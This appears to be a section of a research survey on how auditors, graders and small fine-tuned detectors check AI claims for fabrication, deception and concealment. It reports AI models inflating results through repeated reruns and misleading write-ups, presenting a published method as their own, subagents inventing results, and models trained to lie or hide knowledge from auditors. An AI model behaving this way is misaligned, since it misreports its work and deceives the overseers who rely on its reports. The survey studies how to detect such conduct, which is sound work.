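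### Correct, missing and wrong evidence

*MEDFABRIC* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of model size against information. GPT-4o rewrote 646 correct answers to medical questions, then made a false copy of each, usually by changing a single detail such as a name, a number or a negation. In one copy, a finding about patients "with" head injuries became one about patients "without" them. Detectors then classified one answer at a time as fabricated or not. The detectors included GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters.

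The scores below are macro F1. An F1 score for each of the two kinds of answer combines the share of those answers the detector finds with how often it is right when it uses that label, and macro F1 is the average of the two scores. Guessing at random scores about 50, and giving every answer the same label scores 33.3.

| Evidence | Qwen3-4B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage | 71.1 | 91.3 |
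| Passage found by a search | 68.2 | 89.5 |
| None | 57.4 | 60.2 |
| Wrong passage | 35.0 | 47.2 |

The paper's abstract describes a fall from 91% to 35%, which combines GPT-4o's best score with Qwen3-4B's worst. GPT-4o itself fell to 47.2.

Given the correct passage, the small model scored 11 points higher than GPT-4o did without it. That gap overstates the value of the passage, because Kwok and colleagues kept only the fabrications that GPT-4o had wrongly preferred to the true answer. On MedHallu, an older dataset, the small model still led under the same conditions, by 78.6 to 64.3, so the selection is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

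Capability mattered more when the models had the correct passage. The gap between the two models was 3 points with no passage and 20 points with the correct one. BioMistral-7B, which its developers had trained on medical text, scored only 40.2 even with the correct passage. Detection also depended on the kind of edit. One detector that used the evidence caught 82% of reversed comparisons, such as "higher" for "lower", and 76% of changed numbers, but only 59% of flipped negations. A flipped negation leaves all the important words in place, so it is harder to spot than a number that doesn't appear in the passage.

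Three annotators with biomedical training scored only 53.3 as a group. Kwok and colleagues say this is because the snippets the annotators saw often lacked the evidence needed to expose the fabrication. This explanation is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's score of 89.5 on passages found by a search. Perhaps the models saw more text than the annotators did, or perhaps GPT-4o could recognise its own edits.

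Kwok and colleagues conclude that detectors trust a wrong passage and are misled by it, but the small model's score of 35.0 has another possible explanation. A detector gets about that score by giving nearly every answer the same label. The wrong passages shared almost no distinctive words with the questions, so they could hardly have favoured the false answer over the true one. A detector that found no support for either might well label both fabricated, which would give it a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as a coin flip. Under either explanation, the detector would have done better with no passage.

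Krumdick and colleagues also tried wrong references. Slightly wrong ones led graders to reject correct answers and could be worse than no reference, but completely unrelated ones did not have this effect. Unlike the medical detectors, which had little knowledge of their own, these graders could answer many of the questions unaided, so they may have ignored a reference that was obviously irrelevant.

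A simple filter can catch irrelevant passages. Kwok and colleagues mixed correct and wrong passages in equal numbers and had the detector skip any case where the passage shared few distinctive words with the question. The detector answered half the cases, nearly all with correct passages, and its score rose from 61.0 to 74.2. A passage about the right drug but the wrong group of patients would probably pass this filter, and could do more harm because it looks relevant. Retrieving such a passage should be rare on this dataset, where an ordinary search found the correct passage more than 90% of the time.

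### Graders that overrule the reference

A grader can also be given the right answer and ignore it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen graders on four sets of factual questions. They replaced each reference answer with a false one and told the graders to mark answers against the reference they were given. Each grader saw one answer that matched the reference and one that did not, so random guessing would score 50%. In a random swap, the false reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as an unrelated person's name for a question about a goalkeeper. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer, such as a different goalkeeper.

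The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the graders lost. SciQ contains school science questions, and PopQA contains mostly "who" questions.

| Grader | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap | PopQA, random swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.6 | 15.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 |
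| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

Llama-3.3-70B had the largest single loss, falling from 96.0% to 36.2%. A score that far below 50% means it accepted answers that contradicted the reference about 28 percentage points more often than answers that matched it. Among the seven graders in the paper's main results, GPT-4o lost the most under plausible swaps on all four datasets.

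The loss seems to occur because the reference conflicts with the answer the grader would give on its own. When Lee and colleagues used a wrong answer that the grader had given as the reference, almost all of the loss disappeared. The loss was also greater when the false reference named a famous person than an obscure one. Larger models were not reliably better, and Qwen-3-30B was more vulnerable than Qwen-3-4B. More detailed instructions, worked examples and prompts to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

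Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of current graders, but their results suggest it is easing. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost far less than the ordinary version, and GPT-5 lost almost nothing. Random swaps also exaggerate the danger, because a reference that names the wrong kind of person looks like a clerical error. Krumdick and colleagues saw graders overrule wrong references, as a careful person would, and mark answers correctly as a result.

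A grader with privileged information may ignore a reference answer that is true but surprising, because it looks much like a wrong one. This is most likely when the answer contradicts what everyone expects, which is also when the answer is most valuable. Suppose a trial of a popular drug finds no benefit, and a frontier model claims that the drug worked. A grader that has the unpublished result but shares the frontier model's priors may pass the false claim and flag a true one.

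### Having the answer and knowing what to do with it

Xu's experiments on data leaks distinguish having the answer from knowing how to use it. An assistant that serves several customers tells one of them a stored personal detail, such as a delivery address, and a monitor must decide whether the detail belongs to that customer or to another. Xu drew both customers' details from the same small pool of interchangeable values, so a leak could not be detected from the conversation alone. The monitors ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

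Monitors that had the customer's true stored value, but no instructions for using it, averaged 68.2% balanced accuracy, and one scored 49%. All six models tested scored 100% when they had both the value and an explicit rule for comparing it with what the assistant said. Xu also tried the rule without the value, telling monitors to imagine what the assistant would have said if the other customers' data had been different. They scored 50.4%, and what they imagined matched the true response only 1.2% of the time. When Xu reran the request with those customers' data changed, monitors that used the rule to compare the two responses scored 90.0%.

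The score for imagined runs could hardly have been better, because imagining a response adds no evidence. The 68.2% score is more informative. Any of these models can easily check whether two short values match, so most of the missing 32 points were probably lost because the models didn't identify this comparison as the task.

The perfect score should carry over to claims that an auditor can check by comparing two values, such as the number of rows in a file. It provides little evidence about claims that need interpretation, because the task is artificial and its rule requires no judgment. The task covers 40 kinds of personal detail, with only four possible values for each.

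*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared grading procedures on longer answers while keeping the references the same. Graders labelled each answer as supported, partly supported or unsupported by its reference. In one set of ambiguous questions, each with several correct answers, half of the test answers included only half of the reference's content. When graders were told to list the answer's claims and look for each in the reference, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 55.5% of these incomplete answers and the much lighter Gemini Flash Lite recognised 12.5%. When they instead listed the reference's claims and looked for each in the answer, Opus recognised 95% and Flash Lite 74.5%, so the lighter model with the second procedure did better than the stronger model with the first.

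The second procedure suited this test unusually well because Zhang made the incomplete answers by cutting the list of correct answers in half. It would be poor at finding fabrications, because a grader that goes through only the reference's claims never checks anything the answer has added. Listing the answer's claims makes the grader check each one for support. On a set of common misconceptions, checking the answer's claims this way was at least as accurate as an overall judgement for all four graders Zhang tried.

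### What a grader adds to a comparison program

When a grader only has to match one value against another, ordinary code can do it more cheaply and without beliefs of its own. In another of Xu's tests, the leaked value was the wrong kind of value, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program that checked each value against a list scored 100%, while nine language models averaged 60.9%. Two frontier models had also certified an early version of Xu's benchmark as sound, but a simple statistical test found a flaw in it. In 25 of 28 comparable pairs, the leaked value was the larger or later one.

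Programs grade less reliably when a correct answer can take more than one form. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) used a program to score the calls that agents make to software tools, and compared its verdicts with a person's on 120 records. The two agreed between 92.5% and 98.3% of the time on three measures but only 82.5% of the time on the fourth, because the program penalised permitted extra arguments that the person accepted. A programmer could fix that fault by changing the rule, but anticipating every acceptable variation in ordinary prose is difficult.

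For the Olympiad problems, Zhou and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether final answers are mathematically equivalent. Its correlation with the experts was 0.60, higher than that of every grader without the reference solutions and all but three of the graders with them. The best grader reached 0.71, a modest improvement. The program calls a tie whenever both final answers are wrong, which is common on problems this hard, while a grader with the full solution can identify which attempt got further. An auditor who needs to know only whether the final answer is right would gain little from the grader.

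Counting shared words is cruder still, but it can be enough to judge overall quality. *BLEUBERI* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for sharing words and phrases with good reference answers. The model averaged 45.3 across four benchmarks, against 44.1 for the same model trained with a learned grader. This method would be almost useless against the medical fabrications, which are worded almost identically to the true answers. Kwok and colleagues also gave the correct passages to a small model built to judge whether one text follows from another. It scored only 56.6, against 71.1 for Qwen3-4B. A general language model does better here because it can find the relevant sentence in a passage and notice when one changed word alters the meaning.

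*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes a small model that compares answers with references, as one option between word counting and a large grader. The small model is more robust than word matching. Another model produced the labels used to assess it, and those labels matched people's judgments on 97.5% of 3,212 answers. Some of the disagreements involved long answers with several valid intermediate results, which made it hard for the labelling model to identify the final answer.

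Some claims are too open-ended for any reference answer to settle. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) notes that a question may have no single correct label because it is ambiguous or because raters disagree for good reasons. Developers who choose a grader by its agreement with one label per item can end up with a grader that performs as much as 34% worse than one chosen by other methods. If a model reports that a drug lowered blood pressure by 12 points and calls the result promising, a grader with the trial data can check the 12 points. Whether the result is promising depends on the alternatives, the side effects and how much risk a patient will accept, and an expert's written answer would give the grader only one view on that question.

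## Small models trained on data the larger model lacks

A grader with a reference answer can check only questions that somebody has already answered. To check new ones, a developer can *fine-tune* a model (train it further on examples of one task) using past cases with known outcomes. The information is then in the model's weights, and an auditor can ask the model about cases that have no answer yet.

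A higher score after fine-tuning is hard to interpret because it can have several causes. The examples may contain facts that the larger model never saw, or they may only provide practice at a task for which both models already have the facts. They may also teach superficial cues, such as that newer methods tend to beat older ones, which work on the test but fail when the claims change. Only the new facts are privileged information, since the larger model could get the same practice.

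### Predicting which research idea will win

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to predict the results of AI experiments from descriptions of the ideas being tested. Each question describes two ideas, such as two ways of tricking a model into breaking its rules, and asks which did better on most of a set of benchmarks. The ideas and results came from conference papers. After fine-tuning on 6,000 pairs, the system, which could also search for related papers, was right on 77.0% of 1,585 new pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% with the same search tool, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about the same.

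GPT-4.1 is not a small model, so this experiment shows what special training adds but gives little evidence about size. The untuned models may also have been better than their scores suggest. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right idea both times. A model guessing at random would score 25% if it guessed separately each time and 50% if it kept its first guess. If GPT-4.1 changed its answer with the order on 30% of pairs, its score of 51.9% would mean it was right on 74% of the rest.

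To guard against leakage, Wen and colleagues used only test pairs with at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends. The search tool returned only papers from before that date. People also checked the test pairs against the original papers.

Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing (NLP) attempted 45 of the pairs, with five people voting on each. The majority vote was right on 48.9% of these pairs and the system on 64.4%. The gap is seven pairs, which is too small to rule out luck. Choosing the best expert on each topic with hindsight raised the human score to 60.0%, two pairs behind the system.

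The strongest control against leakage used 33 pairs from projects that had never appeared online. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. The system was right on 21 of the 33 pairs (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each pair compared a new idea with an established baseline, so always choosing the baseline would also beat random guessing if most new ideas fail.

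Papers usually report that their own method won, so a system could score well just by spotting the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy barely depended on whether the newer idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't make the system favour them. The researchers then had a language model propose other possible cues and tested 289 of them. On average, the system scored 81.3% when a cue pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it did not. Cues such as complexity and specialisation therefore seem to account for some of its success but not most of it.

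### The same task with 8 billion parameters

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained much smaller models on a similar task. They made 11,488 pairs from the public leaderboards of Papers with Code, a website that tracked benchmark results, and used 10,619 for training and 869 for testing. Each question was about a single benchmark, and they also required the models to give the same answer when the order of the pair was reversed.

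The table shows the percentage of pairs each model got right on the main test, on 705 pairs from outside NLP, and on Wen and colleagues' test set. One version of Qwen3-8B learned to name the winner immediately, and another to write out its reasoning first.

| Model | Main test | Other fields | Wen's test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untuned, with reasoning | 25.3 | 12.6 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to answer directly | 77.1 | 45.7 | 63.4 |
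| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason first | 71.4 | 49.1 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to answer directly | 56.5 | 31.2 | 41.9 |
| GPT-5, untuned, highest reasoning setting | 61.1 | 46.0 | not tested |

On the main test, the best small model beat GPT-5 by 16 points. In other fields the two scored about the same, both below the 50% that a model could get by guessing and sticking to its guess. The results on Wen and colleagues' pairs are better evidence that the training transfers, because those pairs came from a different source and shared no ideas with the training data. However, the small models did not match the fine-tuned GPT-4.1's 77.0%.

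Mule and colleagues split the main data by idea, so no test idea appeared in training. They did not split it by date, and the training set included other entries from the same leaderboards and years. The cutoff date of Qwen3's original training data is also unknown. Mule and colleagues argue that the model did not simply remember the results, because it scored so badly before fine-tuning. This is weak evidence, since a model may have been trained on a result but be unable to use it until it is trained on the task. A better control is a set of 52 pairs from 2025 or later, all outside NLP, on which the best trained version got 30 right and GPT-5 got at most 27.

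Recency is a more serious problem on the main test. The newer idea performed better in 55% of the test pairs and the older one in 21%. In the rest, both ideas were from the same year. Always choosing the newer idea, and tossing a coin when both were from the same year, would score about 67%, which is higher than GPT-5's score. On the pairs with the widest gaps in performance, this rule would score 84%, and the small model trained to answer directly scored 85%.

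The descriptions left out dates, but a model may infer them from the methods. The version trained to answer directly was right on 84.9% of pairs in which the newer idea had won and 69.7% of pairs in which the older one had. The version that reasoned first sometimes justified its choice on the grounds that one idea was more recent.

The directly trained model also got 65.4% of the same-year pairs right, so recency does not explain all of its accuracy. Without GPT-5's score on those pairs, it is unclear how much of the small model's lead over GPT-5 would remain without the help of recency.

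### Untuned models on newer experiments

Untuned models score much lower when they must predict a result in the natural sciences instead of choosing between two ideas. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The researchers turned off web search and used only papers published after March 2025, which they say is later than the models' training data. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. These scores are not comparable with those on pairs of ideas, because many of the questions required a number or an explanation.

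The experts were far better than the models at telling which of their own predictions to trust. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they judged impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they judged most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. An auditor relying on a model like this could not use its confidence to pick out its good predictions.

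SciPredict also shows how unreliably models use information in their weights. Background facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about 3 points on average. Sehwag and colleagues then removed the facts each model already knew, over 70% of the list for every model. Most models did worse with the shortened list, so including facts in the prompt helped even when the model already knew them. When models wrote their own background notes, accuracy usually fell.

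Newer models are getting better at predicting experimental results without special training. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments, given the results of earlier experiments in the same project. Each error was divided by the typical change from one experiment to the next. Predicting no change in score gave an average error of 0.61, and the lowest achievable error was about 0.21 because of random variation between repeat runs. Models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures. Leakage is unlikely because Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks and have not released them.

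*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) tests five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on a similar question, using 288 ideas with measured results. It cites earlier work in which untuned models picked the better of two options more often than chance, so a small model's lead over GPT-5 may not carry over to current frontier models.

### Specialist judges of misbehaviour

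Small models can also learn to recognise misbehaviour in another model's answers. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give bad advice on unrelated subjects. In one experiment, a researcher fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 3 12B, one on insecure code and one on secure code. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma judge, trained on other examples from the same collection, then scored their answers to everyday questions, such as whether deli meat is safe during pregnancy. The judge gave slightly higher misalignment scores to the answers from the model trained on insecure code. Neither Claude Sonnet 4.5, following a written prompt, nor the small Gemma model before its training could tell the two models apart.

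The copy trained on secure code was an essential control. The researcher found that without it, a judge that seems to detect misalignment may only be detecting that a model was fine-tuned. An earlier judge had looked impressive but turned out to flag harmlessly fine-tuned models as often as misaligned ones.

On coding questions, the judge preferred the secure model's answer about 66% of the time, and Sonnet did so about 64% of the time. Sonnet caught a dangerous use of a command that runs text as code, but the judge missed it. That command did not appear in the judge's training examples.

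The researcher then gave the judge to auditing agents running on Sonnet. The agents were investigating models from AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In a small trial, the judge seemed to raise the agents' success rate from 48% to 60%, but the overall gain disappeared with more runs. The judge helped the agents expose a model that manipulated its own reward, which they had struggled to do without it. It also made them worse at finding a secret loyalty that they could already identify well. It did not clearly help with two behaviours missing from its training.

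One likely reason is that the agents used the judge mainly to confirm what they already suspected. In the initial trial, 98% of their voluntary calls to the judge scored a single answer they had just elicited to test a theory. The judge also gave them little information, because Sonnet 4.5 had labelled the examples used to train it for these audits, and it mostly learned to reproduce Sonnet's judgments.

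### Lie detectors on unfamiliar lies

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues tested whether special training carries over to new kinds of misbehaviour. They collected lies from open models in 12 settings, including flattery, denying an ability and giving false reasons for an answer. They then trained Gemma 3 models on half the types of lie and tested them on the other half.

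They measured performance by *AUROC*, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar types of lie, but the trained detector reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than prompting the same model. Larger models often did better with no special training, and Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99.

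How well a detector transferred depended on how similar the lies looked. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on models that pretended to be bad at chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on lies told while playing a role. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 training examples, which also suggests that the detectors were learning something simple. However, about a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with more information, so some failures may reflect disagreement about what counts as a lie.

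### When a small auditor seems to beat a frontier judge

Shin (2026), in *Exposure is not manifestation*, compared a 146-million-parameter auditor with a frontier model acting as a judge. The test used 720 replies from three models. Half came from models instructed to flatter users, make users dependent on them or invent shared memories, and half came from matched models instructed to be honest. Both the auditor and the judge had to determine whether the model had received the bad instructions (*exposure*) and whether the reply showed the bad behaviour (*manifestation*). Only 61% of the replies written under bad instructions showed the behaviour.

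The table gives AUROC scores. These depend on the form of the answers, because a confidence score can rank replies more finely than a yes or no.

| Form of the answers | Exposure: auditor | Exposure: judge | Manifestation: auditor | Manifestation: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor gives a score, judge says yes or no | 0.804 | 0.718 | 0.690 | 0.811 |
| Both give a score | 0.804 | 0.834 | 0.690 | 0.958 |
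| Both say yes or no | 0.736 | 0.718 | 0.660 | 0.811 |

The small auditor beat the judge on exposure only in the first comparison. There, the judge had to answer yes or no to whether the behaviour appeared, and Shin scored that same answer against both targets. The small auditor's lead disappeared when the judge answered a separate question about exposure and could give a confidence score.

Shin trained the classifier that reads the auditor's internal state on two of the three models and tested it on the third, so it could not rely on having seen that model's style. The paired replies also came from the same model and context. But the judge had no training examples, so the auditor had the advantage of training as well as any advantage in information. Another frontier model had decided which replies showed the behaviour, so the judge's lead on manifestation may partly reflect agreement between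 similar models.

The small auditor could still be useful alongside the judge, because it caught 37 of the 64 replies with bad behaviour that the judge missed. Counting a reply as flagged if either one flagged it raised the share of bad replies caught from 72% to 88%, but also raised the share of good replies wrongly flagged from 0.4% to 25%.

An auditor looking for fabrications is usually better off detecting manifestation, because a detector of pressure would also flag a model that was under pressure to invent a result but reported honestly.

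### Models that conceal what they know

In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tested a 1-billion-parameter classifier on models that were hiding knowledge of a topic, such as athletes or wars. Some models had learned to hide it through further training, and others were following a prompt. The classifier was given short stories the models had written and predicted whether each came from a model that was hiding something. It never saw the models discuss the hidden topic.

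To test whether the classifier generalised, Ashok and colleagues trained it on other models hiding other topics. It still identified models trained to conceal knowledge more than 95% of the time, probably because that training had made their writing less fluent and more repetitive. It might well have also flagged models whose writing was damaged in some other way. The classifier mostly failed on models that concealed knowledge because of a prompt, reaching at most 73% even after training on stories from the model it was auditing.

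Prompted concealment also became harder to detect as the audited model grew. In the Qwen3 family, detection accuracy fell as model size rose from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. On Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, accuracy was no better than chance, even with training stories from the same model.

Replacing the classifier with one of 8 billion or 70 billion parameters did not help. This suggests that the stories contained little evidence of concealment, in which case no auditor could do much better. However, the classifiers gave every story the same label, which can also happen when training goes wrong.

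Cooney and colleagues found that all four of their detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt had induced the lie, so detection does not always get harder with size. Their detectors used the lie itself, whereas Ashok and colleagues' classifier used only unrelated stories. Training also had opposite effects in the two studies. Cooney and colleagues report that, for detectors that used a model's internal activity or output probabilities, median balanced accuracy fell from 81–85% on prompted lies to 50–65% on models trained to lie.

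### What the special training supplies

Practice at the task appears to explain most of the improvement in Wen and colleagues' experiment. All 6,000 training pairs date from before the end of GPT-4.1's original training data, so the model may already have seen many of the papers, yet fine-tuning still raised its score by 25 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's original data ends in September 2021, so far more of the examples would have been new to it, but the same fine-tuning raised its score by only 9 points, from 45.0% to 53.7%. If unseen facts were the main cause, GPT-3.5 should have improved more, though it is also a weaker model and may have been less able to learn from them.

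Mule and colleagues' results fit the same explanation, with recency as an additional cue. GPT-5 may also have seen the public leaderboards that supplied their training data, but it certainly lacked practice on more than 10,000 labelled pairs. The two trained 8-billion-parameter models differed by 21 points after the same training, so the choice of starting model also matters a great deal.

Private data is a more plausible explanation for the results of the detector experiments. The Gemma judge had examples from the same collection that had corrupted the audited model, and Sonnet did not. Ashok and colleagues' classifier did better on prompted concealment when it had stories from the audited model. In both cases the useful information was about how one model had gone wrong, and it helped little with other models or other faults. Giving Sonnet some of the insecure-code examples in its prompt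 would be an easy way to test whether it lacked anything besides that data.

A clean test would train both models on the same public examples, then train only the small one on additional private facts. If the small model did better only on questions that depended on those facts, its advantage would come from the information. A control would train another copy of the small model on false versions of the facts, giving it the same practice without the information. None of these studies ran such a test, so they do not show that a small model can beat a frontier model that has had equal practice at the task because the small model has private data in its weights.

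### A better prediction does not expose a fabrication

Even if a small model did have better information, its results would show only that it predicts better. GPT-5's wrong picks are errors, and they would be fabrications only if it also made something up, such as a claim to have run the experiment. Sehwag and colleagues had a language model classify the mistakes in SciPredict, and it found invented information in about 54% of the wrong answers. It had to read the answers to find this, because a wrong prediction alone doesn't show whether the answering model invented something to support it.

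A good predictor's disagreement is also weak evidence against a report. Suppose an agent reports that idea A beat idea B, but a reference model that picks the true winner 77% of the time favours B. Assume 2% of such reports are fabricated and name the winner at random, and the rest are true. The reference model will disagree with 23% of the true reports and 50% of the fabricated ones, so its disagreement raises the probability of fabrication from 2% to only about 4%. If every fabricated report named the wrong winner, the probability would still be only about 6%.

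An agent that invents a plausible result would be even harder to catch, because the result would tend to match the reference model's predictions. Most of the reports the reference model flagged would be honest accounts of surprising results. Its flags could help an auditor decide which experiments to repeat first, but the auditor would need the actual result to show that a report was false, and a record of the work to show that the agent had made it up.

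## Testing claims against results known only to their authors

Before publishing a result that only they know, researchers can give their question to a frontier model, let it work on the problem and report what it did, and compare the report with their own findings. The model could not have seen the answer in training and can't find it online. The researchers' findings are stronger evidence than a fine-tuned model's prediction of the result, and this method can be used on much harder questions than those for which graders usually receive reference answers.

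### A training method the models had not seen

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI used a version of this design to test whether models can invent new ways of training other models. The target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues had published in January 2026. In reinforcement learning on code or maths, a model usually learns only whether its attempt succeeded. SDPO also uses feedback on why an attempt failed, such as an error message. Because the method was already public, Epoch chose two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and cut off their internet access.

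Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time to develop a method that would beat a strong baseline. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope. Sol seems to have achieved even this by copying existing methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

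Both models' write-ups made these results look better than they were. When the models stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics. Both write-ups also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or drew on earlier work.

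Epoch's researchers found the reruns by reviewing the models' work. In the transcripts, both models recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Owen and Bye are unsure whether this was cheating, confusion or incoherence, and they say the write-ups were not directly untrue. But Fable 5 claimed an improvement despite having evidence that it was not real, so the claim counts as a fabrication.

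Someone who had never heard of SDPO could have found the reruns in the transcripts. SDPO's scores showed how far the two models had fallen short, but not whether Sol's own method worked.

Before Epoch finished its write-up, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It searched the starting code for the term "SDPO" but never mentioned that its method came from earlier work. The researchers could recognise the method because they knew the paper. An auditor who knows a result can therefore detect when a model presents it as its own work, even if the model was trained on that result.

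Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several failed experiments, and presented as its main novelty a change that contributed little to its score. Neither of the newer models matched the original paper's score, and Fable 5 still fell short when Epoch gave it the paper's text. Missing information was therefore not the only reason for the first two failures.

### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 a research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agent wrote as they would a conference submission.

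One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a model that makes predictions from tables has changed in kind. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, GPUs and web access. It ran hundreds of experiments and did all the engineering, but made little progress on either question.

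The authors rejected both papers. David Africa gave the personas paper 2 out of 6. He called its experimental choices "bizarre" and said its results seemed to come from choices made after the fact. The agent had studied a few traits that looked hand-picked, using a small training set that it barely justified. Viet Nguyen gave the other paper 1 out of 6. The agent had tried and dropped six approaches within fourteen hours, then argued that no such detector could exist. Nguyen called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failures and saw no original contribution. Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow.

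If the original authors had a working detector, it would refute the agent's claim. But Nguyen's objection did not depend on one, and a careful reader could have made it without the authors' results. The agent's own reviewer, a subagent that saw only the finished paper, raised many of the same points. It called the traits "hand-picked" and noted that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not rule out others. The reviewer did not accept any draft in about fifteen rounds of revision.

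The subagent was more lenient than the authors, mostly recommending a "weak reject", and it listed the most serious flaws among many minor ones. So the authors' experience with the problem may have mainly helped them judge how serious each flaw was. However, both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

Kirgis and colleagues also read the raw model calls and the code, and found no sign that the final papers hid or misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught the problem each time.

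GPT-5.6 Sol behaved quite differently in the two studies. It inflated its results for Epoch, but when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the question about tables, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. This may be because Epoch's task required a higher score, which the model could get through reruns, whereas it could report a failure in a research paper. With one task in each study, this is only a guess.

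### How mathematicians judged the First Proof answers

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research and posted encrypted answers, which they released on 13 February. Each question had a proof of roughly five pages or less. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) described the exercise in *First Proof* and invited anyone to try the questions with an AI system. They set no formal grading scheme, so mathematicians discussed the submitted proofs on a message board and reached an informal consensus. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some of the proofs were nearly impossible to check, and in some cases the organisers could not tell how much of the work a person had done.

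*RMA* (2026), which describes a system of agents for research mathematics, later had experts independently judge first-batch proofs without knowing which system wrote each one. It counted a proof as correct or incorrect only if every expert agreed, and as inconclusive otherwise.

For a second batch of ten problems, in June, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 referees. Two or three experts judged each of 39 proofs without knowing which of four systems had produced it. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven problems received at least one proof that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A common fault was to work through the routine steps in detail and skip over the hardest one, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. An auditor can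 catch a false citation with only the cited paper, but needs expertise to find a gap in the hardest step, even with the withheld proof.

The referees often disagreed. To build a test for automatic proof checkers, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) left out the proofs from one error-prone system. Of the other 29 or 30, it kept the 16 on which the referees agreed. Only 3 of those were correct.

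A third batch in October tested five systems on ten problems. ProofCouncil passed nine, GPT-6 Astra seven, and the weakest system none. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling these results with the second batch, because the problems and the scoring had changed.

### Correct answers that differ from the withheld one

In the second batch, AI systems produced arguments that differed from the human ones on three problems. One was a correct proof about random processes that took a new approach and impressed the referees. An auditor that flagged every proof unlike the withheld one would have rejected it. If half of a model's proofs were correct and a third of those took a new approach, such an auditor would catch every wrong proof, but a quarter of the proofs it flagged would be correct and original.

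Epoch avoided this problem by comparing gains instead of methods, so any method that worked would have counted. However, reruns can inflate a score. Kirgis and colleagues relied on authors who had already chosen their own approach to the question and knew that an AI had written the paper. They acknowledge that either factor could have biased the reviews. First Proof's referees put the most weight on whether a proof was correct, which is the fairest standard for an unfamiliar argument but also the hardest to apply.

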